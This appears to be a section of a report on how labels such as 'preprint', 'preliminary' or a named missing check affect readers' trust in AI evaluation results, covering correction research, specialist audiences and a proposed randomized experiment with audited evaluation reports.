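Wingen and colleagues argue that it is better to err on the side of caution and make readers more wary of preprints. For AI evaluations, whether wariness is the cautious response depends on the result. Readers who discount a preliminary report that a model is harmless will probably want more tests, but they may do nothing if they discount one that says it can break into networks. A lab that issues an early warning could therefore also tell readers what to do while the checks continue.

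### Product labels and corrections

None of these experiments tested software labeled "beta" or "experimental", so they provide little evidence about labels that mainly mean a product will change. Users might treat "beta" as a reason to test their own code before upgrading, or as a sign that they are getting the newest features early.

The closest evidence on standing disclaimers beside AI results is the finding that readers didn't notice the word "estimated". A warning that AI can make mistakes is more explicit, but it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, and users who see it hundreds of times a week may stop reading it. An experiment would have to follow people for weeks to measure whether they do, and the preprint experiments each showed readers a notice only once.

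Psychologists have studied corrections for longer than provisional labels. In a typical experiment, people read a report of a fictional event with a false detail, then read a correction, and later answer questions about what happened. Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on the false detail, but many still use it in their reasoning even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It gives reason to doubt that a lab can fully undo a mistaken headline's influence on readers by publishing a correction later.

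A corrected evaluation score differs from those fictional stories in some ways. When METR cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, it gave readers a new number to replace the old one, and people give up a false explanation more easily when they have another to replace it. But experimenters show readers the correction to a story within minutes or days, while many people who saw METR's earlier estimates never saw the new ones. A provisional label could plausibly make a later correction easier to accept, since readers would have expected changes, but the preprint experiments didn't test this because they didn't include a correction.

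### Engineers, journalists and officials

None of these experiments used findings from AI evaluations. The participants were members of the public, students and paid survey-takers, while the people who act on evaluation reports are often specialists.

Engineers will probably notice a label more readily. In the last experiment by Wingen and colleagues, the explanation lowered credibility more among people who said they knew how scientific publishing works, although careful readers may have been more likely to say so. The students in the booster study also reacted more than the general public did. But AI researchers read preprints constantly, so they may learn almost nothing from the word "preprint". A sentence such as "nobody outside the team has read the grader" would be news to them, and they could respond by opening the file.

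Journalists read the label themselves and also decide whether their audience sees it. The Journalist's Resource describes a study of online coverage of COVID-19 preprints, in which only a little over half of the stories told readers that the research was a preprint, unreviewed or preliminary. In Nieman Lab, Fleerackers describes journalists who judged preprints by "gut" instinct when a deadline was close or no expert was available. If about 55% of stories carry a notice that shifts belief by 0.25, the average shift across all readers is about 0.14, and less if some skim past it.

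Officials are the hardest group to predict, and experiments on the public's trust in unemployment figures are a poor guide to how they will respond to a label. Officials often read someone else's summary, and they may have to justify a decision later, so a label could give them a reason to wait. Unlike newspaper readers, they can also ask the lab what "preliminary" means.

### An experiment with evaluation reports

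Audits and corrections have produced a stock of evaluation reports with known errors, and researchers could use them to test labels directly. They would need about 40 one-page reports, half of which held up under later checks and half of which turned out to contain a serious mistake, with names removed so that readers wouldn't recognise them. Each reader would get four of each kind at random, without knowing how many were faulty. The researchers would randomly divide readers into four groups:

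- one sees the reports with no notice
- one sees the word "preliminary" on each report
- one sees a sentence naming a missing check, such as "Nobody outside the team has read the grader"
- one sees a range for the main result that allows for the missing check as well as for chance

The researchers would measure belief by asking readers for the probability that later checks will not overturn the main conclusion. Readers would also rate the team that wrote the report, then choose whether to approve a model, refuse it or pay for another test from a limited budget. They would then write two sentences about the result for a colleague, and the researchers would count how many readers mentioned the notice. A week later, half the readers would receive corrections to the faulty reports, and all the readers would answer the belief question again.

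The main measure should be how much more readers believe the sound reports than the faulty ones. Average accuracy would be misleading because half of these reports are faulty, probably far more than in real life, so any notice that made readers more doubtful of every report would appear to help. If "preliminary" lowers belief in both kinds by 10 points, the gap stays the same and the label has only made readers more doubtful. If naming the missing check lowers belief by 5 points for sound reports and 10 for faulty ones, it has helped readers tell them apart.

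The experiment would need about 200 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap, assuming that a reader's individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. Survey companies can easily find 800 members of the public, but not 800 officials. With 100 officials in two groups, one given no notice and one told which check is missing, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 10 points. Engineers could do a longer version with the code and transcripts attached, letting researchers record whether a notice about the grader led anyone to open it.
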